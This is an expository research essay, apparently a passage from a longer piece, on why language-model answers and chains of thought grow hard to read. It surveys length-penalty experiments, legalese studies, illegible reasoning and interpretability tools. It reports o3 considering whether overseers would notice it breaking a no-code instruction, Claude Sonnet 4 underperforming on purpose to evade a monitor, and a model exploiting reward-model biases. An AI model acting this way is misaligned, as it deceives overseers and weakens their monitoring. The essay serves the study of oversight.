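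The researchers ran every combination of four penalties (0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1) and two values of β (0 and 0.04), three times each. The preference for short versions rose with the penalty at both values of β, though more gradually at 0.04. With β at 0, every positive penalty made the model drop "that" more than 98% of the time in both trained constructions where it was optional. People keep or drop the word depending on context, which the model had nearly stopped doing.

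In the runs with neither a penalty nor anything holding the model to its old habits, the preference for the short version ended up anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the random starting conditions. The reward favoured neither version, so the runs that settled firmly on one did so by drift. A strong habit of dropping words can therefore develop without pressure to be brief.

Clark and colleagues then tested constructions that had not appeared in training. The habit carried over to other places where "that" is optional, such as "sure that the door was locked" and "so that we could follow along". Of four unrelated constructions, it carried over only to the choice between "the old house's roof" and "the roof of the old house", and only when β was zero.

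Of the other three, one could not have changed much, because the model already wrote "all the cookies" instead of "all of the cookies" nearly every time. The remaining two did not shift, even though the shorter wording usually saved two tokens instead of one. For example, the model did not start writing "to catch the train" more often in place of "in order to catch the train". It seems to have learned a few particular ways to save words, with little sign of a general preference for short text.

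The experiment shows that a length penalty can change grammar without anyone asking for terse prose. It does not show that the penalty leads to phrases like "verified red". None of the short sentences in the test is hard to read, and the experiment did not aim to produce stacked nouns or phrases in which songs ask for things. The penalty also applied directly to the sentence the model produced, whereas in a frontier model the pressure may fall mostly on the chain of thought. It is therefore still an inference that length pressure explains how a frontier model's final answers read.

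### Hard ideas and hard wording in contracts

A more basic limitation of counting constructions is that a construction linked to difficulty in experiments may cause none in a particular sentence. "The job you hate" and "the cell phone policy you are considering", a phrase from one of Opus 5's essays, both count as object relatives without "that", but few readers would find either hard to read.

Legal theorists have argued that contracts are hard to read because law depends on specialised concepts that ordinary words can't convey precisely. This explanation closely resembles the representation gap. *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2022) tested it by changing the wording and keeping the ideas the same.

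They first compared contracts with nine other kinds of English, in a collection of about 10 million words. According to the abstract, which the research blog beSpacific reproduces, contracts had far more uncommon jargon, passive verbs, unusual capitals and center-embedded clauses, which sit in the middle of other clauses. This comparison resembles the method of Clark and colleagues, but the researchers then ran two experiments with 184 people, who read passages with these features or equivalent passages without them. Readers, even experienced ones, understood and remembered less of the passages with the features.

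Only two of the four features made the documents harder to understand. Center-embedding hurt comprehension most. Uncommon words also hurt, and readers did better with "landlord" and "tenant" than with "lessor" and "lessee". MIT News' *Objection* reports that passive verbs and unusual capitals made the documents no harder to understand, although both are much more common in contracts than elsewhere. Counting the features alone would not have shown which ones cause difficulty.

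An eye-tracking experiment, *Effects of syntactic context on eye movements during reading*, found a similar split. Readers answered 41% of questions correctly after embedded structures and 56% after structures without embedding. Accuracy on active and passive versions differed by less than one percentage point.

For example, one contract sentence begins with "any payment or benefit by the Company", then gives a 22-word definition of "Total Payments" before it reaches "would be subject to excise tax". The plain version completes the point about tax first and puts the definition in separate sentences. The legal content is the same, but the reader no longer has to remember an unfinished clause while reading a definition.

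The same team later tested more than 100 lawyers. MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese* reports that people without legal training recalled about 38% of the original documents and between 45% and 50% of the plain versions. Lawyers recalled more of both, but they also did better with the plain versions, recalling more than 50% of them and about 45% of the originals. This suggests that a specialist who can follow a dense answer from a language model may still remember less of it than of a plain one.

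Another group of lawyers judged the plain contracts to be just as enforceable as the originals, a rough check on whether the rewriting lost content. Ken Adams, a specialist in contract drafting, found this check unconvincing. He points out in *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese* (Adams Drafting) that two passages with the same meaning are equally enforceable by definition, so the question has only one sensible answer.

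Adams also objected to the choice of passages. One of the "legalese" samples used "inter se", which Adams found in only 21 recent contracts on file with the US securities regulator, while "hereunder" appeared in more than 9,000. Starting from unusually obscure wording makes a rewrite look more helpful than it would be for a typical contract. The sample also contained none of the phrases that lawyers dispute, such as "time of the essence" and "consequential damages". Specialised concepts are most likely to matter in those phrases, and plain wording might change their meaning. The experiments therefore show that much of the difficulty of contracts comes from wording, but not that every legal concept has a plain equivalent.

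*Even Laypeople Use Legalese* (Martinez, Mollica and Gibson, 2024) reports a study in which 80 people with no special role in law wrote about crimes and their punishments, sometimes as lawmakers and sometimes as tour guides warning foreign visitors. The content was equally complex, but the laws contained more center-embedding. These writers were able to use plainer wording, but used less of it in the laws because of the kind of document they thought they were producing. A similar test for a language model is to ask it to explain the same finding to two different readers and compare the results.

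### A comprehension test for model text

The contract experiments suggest a test in which people read either a model's original answer or a plain version of it, then answer questions about what they read. Comparing their results would show how much the original wording makes the answer harder to understand. The test could use, for example, this sentence that GPT-5.6 Terra wrote in one of Clark and colleagues' coding sessions: "The most substantive unfixed item is the existing xfailed lazy-intermediate Lookup behavior".

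The researchers should decide how to choose passages before anyone tries to rewrite them. They might take the sentences with the highest scores on the seven measures and add a random sample of others. They have to keep every passage they choose, including those that turn out to be hard to rewrite, to avoid the problem Adams identified.

Next, someone who has the project's files and the whole session writes a plain version. For programmers, "xfailed" describes a test that the project expects to fail. "Lazy" usually means that a program puts off working out a value until it needs it. A likely plain version is therefore:

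"The most important problem I have not fixed is in Lookup, the command that fetches a value from the data. It fails when it has to pass through a value the program has not worked out yet. The problem was there before I started, and the project's tests mark it as a known failure."

A second informed person then lists what the original conveys and looks for each item in the plain version. A programmer would understand from the original that the fault remains, that it is older than the model's changes, that it depends on an unevaluated value, and that the test suite will not raise an alarm about it. The draft leaves out the last item, so a reader could easily assume that a known failure triggers a warning. The writer therefore adds "so running them raises no alarm". The second person also looks for additions, because a writer trying to be helpful may add an explanation that the model never gave.

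The corrected version has 62 words and the original has 12, so the result depends partly on the length limit the researchers set. They should also include the answer's intended readers.

The questions should come from the checked list of content. For this sentence, they could be whether the model fixed the fault, when Lookup fails, whether the model's own changes caused the fault, and whether running the tests will produce a warning. A rewrite like "One lookup problem remains" would be very easy to read, but its readers could answer only the first question. If every version is scored on the same questions, readers of a version that leaves out content will get some answers wrong.

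Readers' impressions can't replace such questions. *Evaluation of an online text simplification editor using manual and automated metrics* tested software for simplifying text. People rated the simplified texts as easier, but their answers improved on only some questions. Asking some of the questions before reading as well helps avoid mistaking an existing difference between groups for an effect of the text. On one true-or-false question, 59% of the people given the simplified text and 33% of those given the original answered correctly before reading. After reading, the scores were 78% and 52%. The gap was 26 points both times, so it gives no sign that simplification helped.

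It also makes sense to test memory and understanding separately, because wording could affect them differently. *What did I sign?*, an earlier study of contracts, found that people with more language experience understood more but did not remember more. A project owner may need to answer a question with the report on the screen, or to recall a warning a day later.

Each reader should see only one version of each passage, chosen at random, with a mix of plain and original versions across passages. A third version can keep the original wording and add the missing background, here a note on what Lookup does and what "lazy" means in the project. Suppose readers answer 40% of the questions correctly from the original, 75% from the plain version and 72% from the original with the note. The missing background would then account for nearly all of the difficulty. If the note raised the score only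 to 45%, sentence structure and word choice would be the more likely causes.

Such a test needs about 380 answers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 38% to 48%, which is similar to the one in the contract research. This figure assumes that all answers are independent. Several answers from one person are not, so the real number is higher. The improvement can also be larger. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, people answered 62% of questions correctly after reading original medical reports and 82% after reading versions simplified by ChatGPT. The gain was smallest for pathology reports, where it was from 51% to 61% and not statistically significant.

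If people who know the project well answer 90% of the questions correctly from the original but only 70% from the plain version, the plain version has lost something the original conveyed. Another writer should then try rewriting the original, because the first may simply have paraphrased it badly. If several informed writers fail on the same passage, it is a candidate for a representation gap.

The test is little use when nobody understands the original, even with the full background, because no person can judge what a plain version should contain. A fresh copy of the model could answer the questions from each version instead. If it did worse with the plain version, that would suggest the plain version had lost content, although the copy might just have more practice with its own style.

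## Testing whether a model needs its odd reasoning text

Clark and colleagues studied final answers that were dense but still English prose. Chains of thought can be much stranger, with stray foreign words, a few English words repeated throughout, or lines of symbols and exclamations. A model writes this text while working, so the obvious test is to change it and check whether the model still gets the right answer.

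### What the odd text looks like

DeepSeek's R1-Zero switched between Chinese and English in the middle of its reasoning and wrote in broken sentences, as DeepSeek noted in its early 2025 technical report on R1. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Fable 5解题解到破防，一句“啊啊啊”刷屏了* (2026) ("Fable 5 cracks while solving a problem"), DeepSeek conceded that the readable examples it later added for R1 somewhat reduced the model's reasoning performance.

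Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, has since found language mixing in OpenAI's Codex 5.3 too. It found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in the English sentences around them, but they were more common when the model was stuck in a repetitive loop. Language mixing can therefore be harmless or a sign of breakdown, depending on the passage.

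The odd vocabulary of OpenAI's o3 is mostly English. In March 2026, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* on OpenAI's alignment blog. It includes excerpts from a version of o3 late in its reasoning training, before any safety training. In one excerpt, the model has instructions not to use code and considers whether anyone would notice if it did: "They can inspect vantage of conversation". Here "vantage" seems to mean something like a record or a view. In another, the words "makes illusions" interrupt a sentence about reward and have no clear meaning.

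Other words changed their meaning without looking odd. The model rarely wrote "watchers" or "scoreboard" early in training, but later it used them more often, and increasingly to mean whoever might be judging it from outside the task. It also used "Redwood", a research organisation's name, for many things to do with evaluation or deception, and wrote it more often than "OpenAI" in five test settings. "Disclaim" and "illusions" are easy to notice, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to read extensively by hand to spot words like "watchers".

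In an interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Schoen estimated that the conspicuous words make sense about a third of the time, mostly where the use is closest to ordinary English. This is an informal impression, though Schoen has read an unusual amount of raw reasoning. Schoen also pointed out that the estimate is biased, because a reader can only recognise the uses that resemble English. The other two thirds could be noise or could have a meaning that readers miss.

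According to Schoen, these words were about as common at the start of training as in web text from 2017, and became far more common as training went on. They appeared more often on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, than on tests of the model's alignment. Apollo first planned to work out a fixed dictionary, but this failed because the words' meanings depended on context.

The fragments attributed to Claude Fable 5 have a less certain origin. On 2 July 2026 a Reddit user posted screenshots of what appeared to be the model's raw reasoning about a competitive programming problem, including "DATA DATA DATA. GO.", "GRRR", "GAAAH" and "PHEW". Anthropic does not normally show this text to users, and it had not commented on the post when 机器之心 reported it a day later. But the screenshots are plausible, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying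 model, had already described Mythos 5's reasoning text as denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

Another Chinese outlet, 爱范儿, went through the screenshots line by line in *太蠢，不配用Claude Fable 5？* (2026) ("Too stupid to deserve Claude Fable 5?") and found that the outbursts follow the steps of the solution. "GRRR" comes just after the model notices that a choice made now can break a limit on an earlier stretch of the path, and just before it writes a new rule that accounts for this in advance. "GAAAH" comes when the model decides to stop theorising and test a simple program against a slow but reliable one. "PHEW" comes after the model has shown that a count stays within its limit, though it almost immediately finds a case where the limit may fail.

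机器之心 describes a more extreme example from the system card. Near the end of training, a model working on a card puzzle shifted from readable English into a private shorthand of suit symbols, arrows and skulls, with one German swear word. A writer on the forum LessWrong worked out most of it. Curly brackets enclosed sets of cards, arrows meant "leads to" or "moves to", and a skull marked a dead end. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, reconstructed nearly all the reasoning without hints.

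This suggests the notes are compressed rather than written in a new language, since Haiku could expand them without having written them. But Haiku comes from the same company as the model that wrote them and may have learned from similar text, so a person might do much worse.

### Reasoning in the answer is not a substitute

Companies often hide a model's chain of thought, so researchers may want to study reasoning that the model writes in its answer instead. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* compared the two kinds of reasoning in six open and proprietary models and found that they differed in how much the model talked to itself, planned its reply, checked its work, backtracked from dead ends and announced the structure of its text. For some models, one or two of these features were enough to distinguish the two kinds with more than 90% accuracy.

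The gap was wider on harder questions and in cases where reasoning changed the model's final answer, the cases that matter most here. It also varied by model family, and a classifier trained on other companies' models worked poorly on Claude. When Claude Sonnet 4 knew of a monitor and tried to underperform without being caught, it succeeded 47% of the time when it reasoned in its answer and 8% when it reasoned in its thinking. An experiment on odd reasoning text therefore needs to use the model's actual chain of thought.

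### Legibility scores for 14 models

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) is the widest survey of illegible reasoning, covering 14 models. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the chains of thought, giving higher scores to less legible text. DeepSeek's R1 attempted 100 GPQA questions three times each, with the multiple-choice options removed.

R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, often produced nonsense phrases, random words and foreign characters before giving coherent final answers. Claude models were noticeably more legible. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to be less legible, and legibility also fell as questions got harder. Jose concluded that monitoring may be least reliable where people most need it.

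R1's average score of 4.30 was oddly close to R1-Zero's 4.59, given that only R1 had trained on readable examples. In 2026 the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated the R1 experiment in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, using the same code but a different hosting company. Anyone can download R1's weights and run the model, and a host that configures it badly can produce nearly random text.

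On the new host, Novita, the average illegibility score fell to about 2.3, and no chain of thought scored above 5. On the original host, Targon, about a fifth had scored 7 or more. The model also got fewer answers wrong on Novita, 29% compared with 40% on Targon. On the questions where Targon's version had been least legible, it was wrong 78% of the time, compared with 48% for Novita's version. Both hosts seem to have stored the model's numbers at the same reduced precision, so precision does not explain the difference.

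Nostalgebraist took the accuracy figures as evidence that the Targon version was the faulty one. Jose agreed that bad hosting had contaminated the results and that some of the paper's claims were no longer well supported. Jose thought the results for the Qwen models, from the same company as QwQ, were probably less affected, but wasn't sure.

The accuracy figures are weaker evidence of whether illegible text helps or harms reasoning. A badly configured host can cause both gibberish and wrong answers, so the gibberish need not have caused the errors. Jose also recalled that illegible text was reduced by a low temperature, a setting that makes the choice of each token less random. Some of the illegible text may therefore have begun when the model happened to pick an unlikely token.

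The grader had its own faults. Three chains of thought on Novita scored 5, and GPT-4o criticized one of them for chemical notation that might confuse readers who did not know it, although the notation came from the subject rather than the writing. Another researcher found that scores varied with the grading model, and that some graders marked down Chinese words that made sense in context. Harder questions usually involve more notation and longer reasoning, so part of the link between difficulty and illegibility could come from the grading.

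*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger survey. Across 90,000 chains of thought from 12 models, the best performers were among the least legible. The paper also found that reward models, which companies use to score text during training, don't give legible text higher scores. Stronger models may have had more training that ignores wording, so the comparison doesn't show that illegible reasoning makes a model better.

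In an exception to the pattern, OpenAI's models became more legible from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, according to Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*. Andresen suspects that OpenAI corrected them deliberately.

### From dots to resampling

Researchers were editing chains of thought before reasoning models existed. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the text short at different points and asked the model to answer immediately. They also inserted mistakes, reworded the beginning of the text, or replaced all of it with dots. The effects of cuts and mistakes varied widely between tasks, and Andresen notes that the model sometimes still gave the right answer despite these changes. Rewording made little difference to accuracy. Dots did not help the model, which suggested that it needed the words and not just the extra computation.

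Dots can help in principle, because a transformer performs a full pass of computation at every position, whatever the token. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small transformers on artificial puzzles, such as finding three entries in a list that add up to zero. With a row of dots before the answer, the models solved puzzles they otherwise failed. They needed special training to learn to use the dots, and ordinary examples of written reasoning were not enough.

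Newer models may not need the special training. Schoen told The Cognitive Revolution that OpenAI's models since GPT-5 sometimes fill their chains of thought with long runs of dots or other repeated tokens, and that experiments on other models have found some benefit from such tokens. So replacing odd text with dots is no longer the same as deleting it. If an experimenter used only dots and accuracy held up, they might wrongly conclude that the model needed nothing in that part of the text.

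More recent work measures single steps by resampling, which means having the model write a passage again many times from the same starting point. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, define the importance of a step s as its advantage, the change it makes to the expected reward:

A(s) = E[R | text so far, s] − E[R | text so far]

R is the reward, here 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model finishes a problem 100 times from just after a certain step and is right 62 times. When it restarts 100 times from just before the step and is free to write something else, it is right 50 times. The step's advantage is 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12.

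Du and colleagues then found that the text of a step only partly reveals how much the step matters. A reader may therefore dismiss an important line because it looks like gibberish, or overrate a clear line that has no effect. *Thought Anchors* and *Thought Branches*, which the interview with Schoen also covers, examined the effects of individual sentences and found that a sentence typically shifts the probability of an outcome without determining it. Rerunning the model once after deleting a phrase therefore provides almost no evidence of whether the phrase matters.

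### A 53% fall and no correlation

Jose also cut chains of thought where they stopped being legible and gave the model only the part before the cut. Accuracy fell by 53%. Jose took this as a sign that the illegible parts contribute to performance.

In another experiment, Jose collected 100 attempts at each of 100 questions and compared legible attempts with illegible ones. Overall, legibility correlated very little with success. On many individual questions, the legible attempts did better or worse than the illegible ones, but these differences largely cancelled out.

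The two results are compatible because one compares the illegible text with legible text, and the other compares it with no further text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model attempts one question 100 times, and 50 attempts stay legible while 50 turn strange halfway through. In each group, 30 attempts end in the right answer, so legibility and success are unrelated in this example. If we cut off the strange attempts where the strangeness begins and ask for an answer immediately, only 14 are right, a fall of 53%.

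The model needed something in the second half of those attempts, and in the legible attempts it got the same thing from readable text. Jose made a related point in reply to nostalgebraist, that illegible reasoning might help a model but still be worse than the legible reasoning it could have used instead. Nostalgebraist's claim, as clarified in the same exchange, was only that the gibberish did not help compared with legible reasoning.

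The fall from 30 correct answers to 14 is also hard to interpret without a control. Cutting the legible attempts at the same halfway point might reduce correct answers just as much, because stopping any calculation early makes a correct answer less likely. The cut also removes everything after it, including later legible text and perhaps the answer itself.

Differences in length can make illegible reasoning look useful. In a follow-up on QwQ, a researcher gave the model complete chains of thought and measured how often it then answered correctly. The less legible ones led to more correct answers, but the effect went away once the researcher controlled for length.

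### Habits left over from training

Jose offered three possible reasons for illegible text: hidden messages, quirks of training, and vestigial tokens, which are useless words left over from training. Reinforcement learning can produce vestigial tokens because it usually rewards or penalises a whole attempt, regardless of which words helped.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and gets 8 right, with a reward of 1 for each. The average reward is 0.5, so training pushes every word in a correct attempt up by 0.5 and every word in a wrong attempt down by 0.5. If "vantage" appears in five correct attempts and three wrong ones, its net push is +1, though it contributed nothing. The next batch will contain slightly more of it. Over many problems these chance pushes should mostly cancel out, but they don't have to, as some of Clark and colleagues' runs without a length penalty showed.

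Schoen's guess about o3 adds a second stage, in which the model sometimes finds a use for words that first became frequent for no good reason. That would explain why "illusions" makes sense in some places and seems empty in others. Schoen thinks the words are much closer to noise than to a secret code, and told The Cognitive Revolution that the model's reasoning contains plenty of unnecessary text. For instance, it copies out entire questions that it could reread, which is hard to reconcile with strong pressure to save tokens.

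Two informal tests suggest the same conclusion. One user added words like "disclaim" and "marinade" to a request, and o3 ignored them and did the task. When the user substituted other random words, o3 commented on them and they visibly affected its output. Another user asked o3 to explain a string of words that o3 often uses. It tried to read the string as a cipher or an acronym, failed, and then started repeating it.

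Schoen has objected to conclusions drawn from tests like these because o3 handles a user's message and its own reasoning as separate channels. A word that means nothing to the model in a request could still affect its reasoning. To find out, researchers would have to edit the reasoning itself.

### An experiment with controls

Researchers first need a model whose chain of thought they can read and change, which in practice means one with open weights. They should check that their copy matches the developer's published scores, since a faulty copy can produce gibberish that the original would not. Before they see any results, they set a rule for what counts as odd. The rule should separate endless repetition, such as "illusions" fifty times in a row, from words with shifted meanings, such as "watchers might check", because the two could well behave differently.

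They then make five versions of each chain of thought. In the first, they delete the odd text. In the second, they instead delete the same number of tokens of ordinary text from about the same position, a control that a plain truncation test lacks. In the third, they replace each token of the odd text with a dot. In the fourth, someone paraphrases the odd text in plain language. In the fifth, the same person paraphrases an equal amount of ordinary text, which shows whether rewriting alone does damage.

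For the last version, the model writes the odd passage again, and the researchers keep only the readable attempts. They must choose these for readability alone, because favouring attempts that led to the right answer would make the comparison meaningless.

The paraphraser must not solve the problem. For example, "♠K→{}, dead" might become "Moving the king of spades to the empty column leads nowhere", but the paraphrase must not say which card to move instead. As in the comprehension test, a second person should check each paraphrase for additions. Replacing each odd word from a fixed glossary would not work, because words like "illusions" change their meaning with context.

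After each edit to the reasoning text, the model answers immediately. A separate run can let it continue thinking first. If accuracy falls only when it has to answer immediately, the model used the text but could rebuild what was missing.

The table gives invented results for 400 problems, as percentages of correct answers. Each column shows a different possible outcome.

| Version of the chain of thought | Content needed | Odd text idle | Only space needed | Plain wording fails |
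|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Odd text deleted | 58 | 70 | 58 | 58 |
| Same amount of ordinary text deleted | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Odd text replaced with dots | 58 | 70 | 69 | 58 |
| Odd text paraphrased plainly | 69 | 70 | 69 | 59 |
| Same amount of ordinary text paraphrased | 69 | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| Odd passage written again, readable attempts only | 70 | 70 | 70 | 60 |

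With 400 problems, the standard error of the difference between two rows is about 3.5 points if the rows are treated as independent. A gap of one or two points could easily be chance, while a gap of 12 is very unlikely to be. Using the same problems in every row usually makes the comparison more precise.

When the model needs the content of its odd text, deleting that text lowers its score by 12 points. Deleting ordinary text lowers it by 10, so the odd text matters about as much as any other part of the reasoning. Replacing the odd text with a plain paraphrase restores the lost points, so the content could have been put in ordinary language, and the oddness comes from some form of poor writing.

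Comparing the paraphrase with the original helps identify why the text is hard to follow. If the plain version takes three times as many tokens, compression is likely. If it is about as long as the original or shorter, as with DeepSeek V3.2's abbreviated animal names, drift is more likely. If the paraphraser mainly had to add facts from elsewhere in the chain of thought, that suggests audience mismatch.

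Text that can be deleted without changing the answer is what a leftover habit would produce. It is evidence against compression, because a model under pressure to save tokens would tend to drop words that have no effect. It is stronger evidence against the representation gap, because a concept that doesn't affect the answer cannot be the one the model had trouble expressing. Such text can still be useful to a monitor, though. Deleting "watchers might check" may not change a calculation, but it would remove the only sign that the model was reasoning about its graders.

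If the model does as well with dots in place of the original text, it was using the positions and not the words. The text is then hard to read because it has no content, and it doesn't show whatever the model computed there. Neither compression nor the gap describes this case well. Drift might explain why the model filled the space with "marinade" rather than another word.

Only the last column supports the representation gap. In that column, deleting the odd text hurts performance, and replacing it with dots, a plain paraphrase or the model's own attempts at readable text doesn't restore performance, while rewriting ordinary text does no harm. Even then, a bad paraphrase or the model's lack of practice with plain wording could explain the result.

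The odd words could also hide a code that depends on the exact tokens rather than their meaning. To check, researchers can have the model rewrite the passage in its own shorthand with different words. This should break such a code but preserve a real concept.

No published experiment on o3's vocabulary includes all these controls. Outsiders cannot edit o3's chain of thought, and Schoen told The Cognitive Revolution that OpenAI's open-weights model, gpt-oss-120b, does not have the same degraded language. Outsiders also have no access to Fable 5's reasoning. R1-Zero and QwQ, which mix languages, are open, so researchers could run the full experiment on them.

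## Reading internal states and comparing them with the text

Suppose a model writes "marinade path unaffected", and its answers stay just as accurate when someone changes "marinade path" to "slow backup route". The paraphrase may have preserved the original meaning, or the phrase may have had no effect on the answers in either version. To find out what the model was representing when it produced "marinade", researchers have to read its internal states, because editing the text can't show this.

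Several methods turn those numbers into words. Anthropic's researchers have moved towards such methods partly because they worry that models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Each method can also produce words that the internal state does not justify, in ways that depend on the method's assumptions.

### Lenses

A model normally scores each token in its vocabulary by comparing it with the vector from the model's last layer. The logit lens makes the same comparison with the vector from an earlier layer, such as layer 20 of 32, and produces a ranked list of tokens. The method assumes that earlier layers use the same coordinates as the last one.

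This is roughly true near the end of a model and less so earlier. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried the lens on a Claude model with a question whose answer was "red". To answer it, the model first had to work out that the question was about Mars. In the later layers the lens showed "Mars" and then "red". In earlier layers it showed fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The lens always ranks some token first, even if the vector has little to do with any word, so it is easy to find meaning in noise.

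A variant called the tuned lens trains a correction for each layer so that the reading from that layer matches the model's final output. On the same question, it showed "red" from a little over a third of the way through the model, and "Mars" only at lower ranks. The tuned lens can therefore make a model look as if it had reached an answer before working it out.

Gurnee and colleagues built a third version, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, from cause and effect. If someone changes the vector at layer 20 very slightly, the change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vectors at that position and later ones. A matrix called a Jacobian records how far each entry of a final vector moves for each entry changed. The researchers averaged these matrices over a thousand prompts to get one matrix J per layer. The two lenses are then

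logit lens: softmax(W · norm(h))

J-lens: softmax(W · norm(J h))

where h is the vector, W holds the stored vectors for all the tokens, and norm rescales its input. Averaging removes what is peculiar to one prompt. What remains is the words that a state tends to make the model write, immediately or later, across many contexts.

The J-lens can still name only single tokens. "Prompt injection" shows up as two separate entries, and a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related. Some of its lists made no sense to the researchers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which improves on the J-lens mostly by discarding groups of positions that gave noisy measurements. In tests they present as preliminary, it revealed intermediate steps more reliably.

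### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict one property from a model's internal state. The usual form is

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. If w · h + b comes to 1.2, the probe gives the property a probability of about 77%. Researchers keep probes simple for the reason that *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) gives: if even a weak predictor can recover a variable, the state must hold it in an easily accessible form.

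A probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only a property that someone has already thought of. It can also learn the wrong property. If the faulty programs in the training examples are longer than the sound ones, a probe meant to show whether the model has detected a bug may measure program length instead. Even a probe that finds the right property may be picking up information that the model never uses.

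### Dictionaries of features

A sparse autoencoder does not need a list of properties in advance. It assumes that each state is approximately a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary,

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

with nearly all the strengths f equal to zero. Training finds directions d that rebuild many states well. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used the method to extract a large number of interpretable features from a transformer with a single layer.

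The method takes an internal state and returns a short list of numbered features, each with a strength. The features have no names, so a person or another model reads the texts in which a feature is strongest and writes a label. This step can introduce invented content. For example, if a feature is strongest in texts about harbours, the labeller may write "ships" when the feature tracks cranes.

A dictionary can also miss a concept altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, studied a model with a hidden tendency to exploit supposed biases in the programs that score answers during training, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The dictionary had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected all the biases. Anyone relying on it could have concluded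 that the model did not represent that idea.

### Single neurons

Researchers turned to dictionaries because a model's individual neurons often seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with fewer neurons than concepts uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

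Work from late 2026 disputes this. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, blames weak tools and flaws in the design of early networks, though the essay is offered as a working hypothesis. After ordinary improvements to the design of one image model, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), concludes that neurons in language models can be described concisely and their activity predicted.

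In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a password-cracking tool and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases because the tool is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, though these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

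If most of what neurons contribute can be named, a model's states are less likely to consist largely of things people have no words for. But Shone and Dunlap interpreted the neurons' outputs with the J-lens, which looks for single tokens. Contributions that match no token would be hard to see this way, and they matter most to the representation gap.

### Decoders that answer in sentences

An activation decoder describes a model's internal states in whole sentences. Patchscopes, an early method from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, inserts a state into a prompt that asks for a description and lets a language model continue. LatentQA, from Pan and colleagues, trains a model to answer questions about an assistant's internal states. In one training example, an instruction makes the assistant talk about quantum mechanics. The researchers know the right answers because they know the instruction.

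Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended LatentQA with much more varied training data, including tasks that involve predicting the text around a state. Their decoders, called activation oracles, take any state and any question, such as "Does the model think the user is upset?", and reply with a sentence.

The oracle may answer correctly by reconstructing the text that the original model read. Suppose the state comes from the end of a complaint about a third missed delivery. The oracle may recover some of the wording from the state and infer from it that the writer is upset, which doesn't show that the original model represented the customer's mood. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies this problem, text inversion, as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate. It proposes training on better conversations and on text the model itself wrote, and giving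 the oracle states from several layers and positions.

An oracle can also guess an answer from the question itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could raise or lower scores by about 10%. In a test with a query about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

Oracles can also fail to report a concept that is present. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a state contains a concept from whether the oracle can turn it into the intended answer. It describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, so an oracle's failure to report a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

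Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed the question. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of the model under study. One turns a state into a description of up to about 500 tokens, and the other tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. The measure of success is

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean state)

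If states lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, and the rebuilt states have an average squared error of 0.15, the score is 0.7. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions contain many invented details. For a text on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims were more likely to be true if they were about the general theme rather than specific details, or if they recurred at neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims also hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average. The researchers ran all these checks on claims about the text the model was reading because they could look up whether those were true, which nobody can do for claims about the model's thinking.

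### The J-space experiments

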